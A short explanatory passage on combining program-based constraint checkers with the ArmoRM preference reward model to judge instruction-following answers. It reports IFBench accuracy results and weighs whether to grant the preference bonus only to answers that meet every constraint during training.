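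A preference score is still useful for comparing answers that pass the checks, since it can separate a helpful explanation from the word "config". Peng and colleagues combined the two signals to choose between answers. In their system, a language model writes a short program to check each exact constraint, and the programs' average result is added to the score from ArmoRM, a preference reward model. The system also checks facts. On the hardest pairs in their own IFBench, where the worse answer breaks only one constraint, ArmoRM alone chose correctly 59.5% of the time and the combined system 78.0%. Across all the pairs, removing the constraint checker lowered the system's accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4%.

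Developers could give the preference bonus only to answers that meet every constraint, much as they could veto images with wrong counts. But few answers would qualify early in training, and the generator would learn little about quality from the rest.
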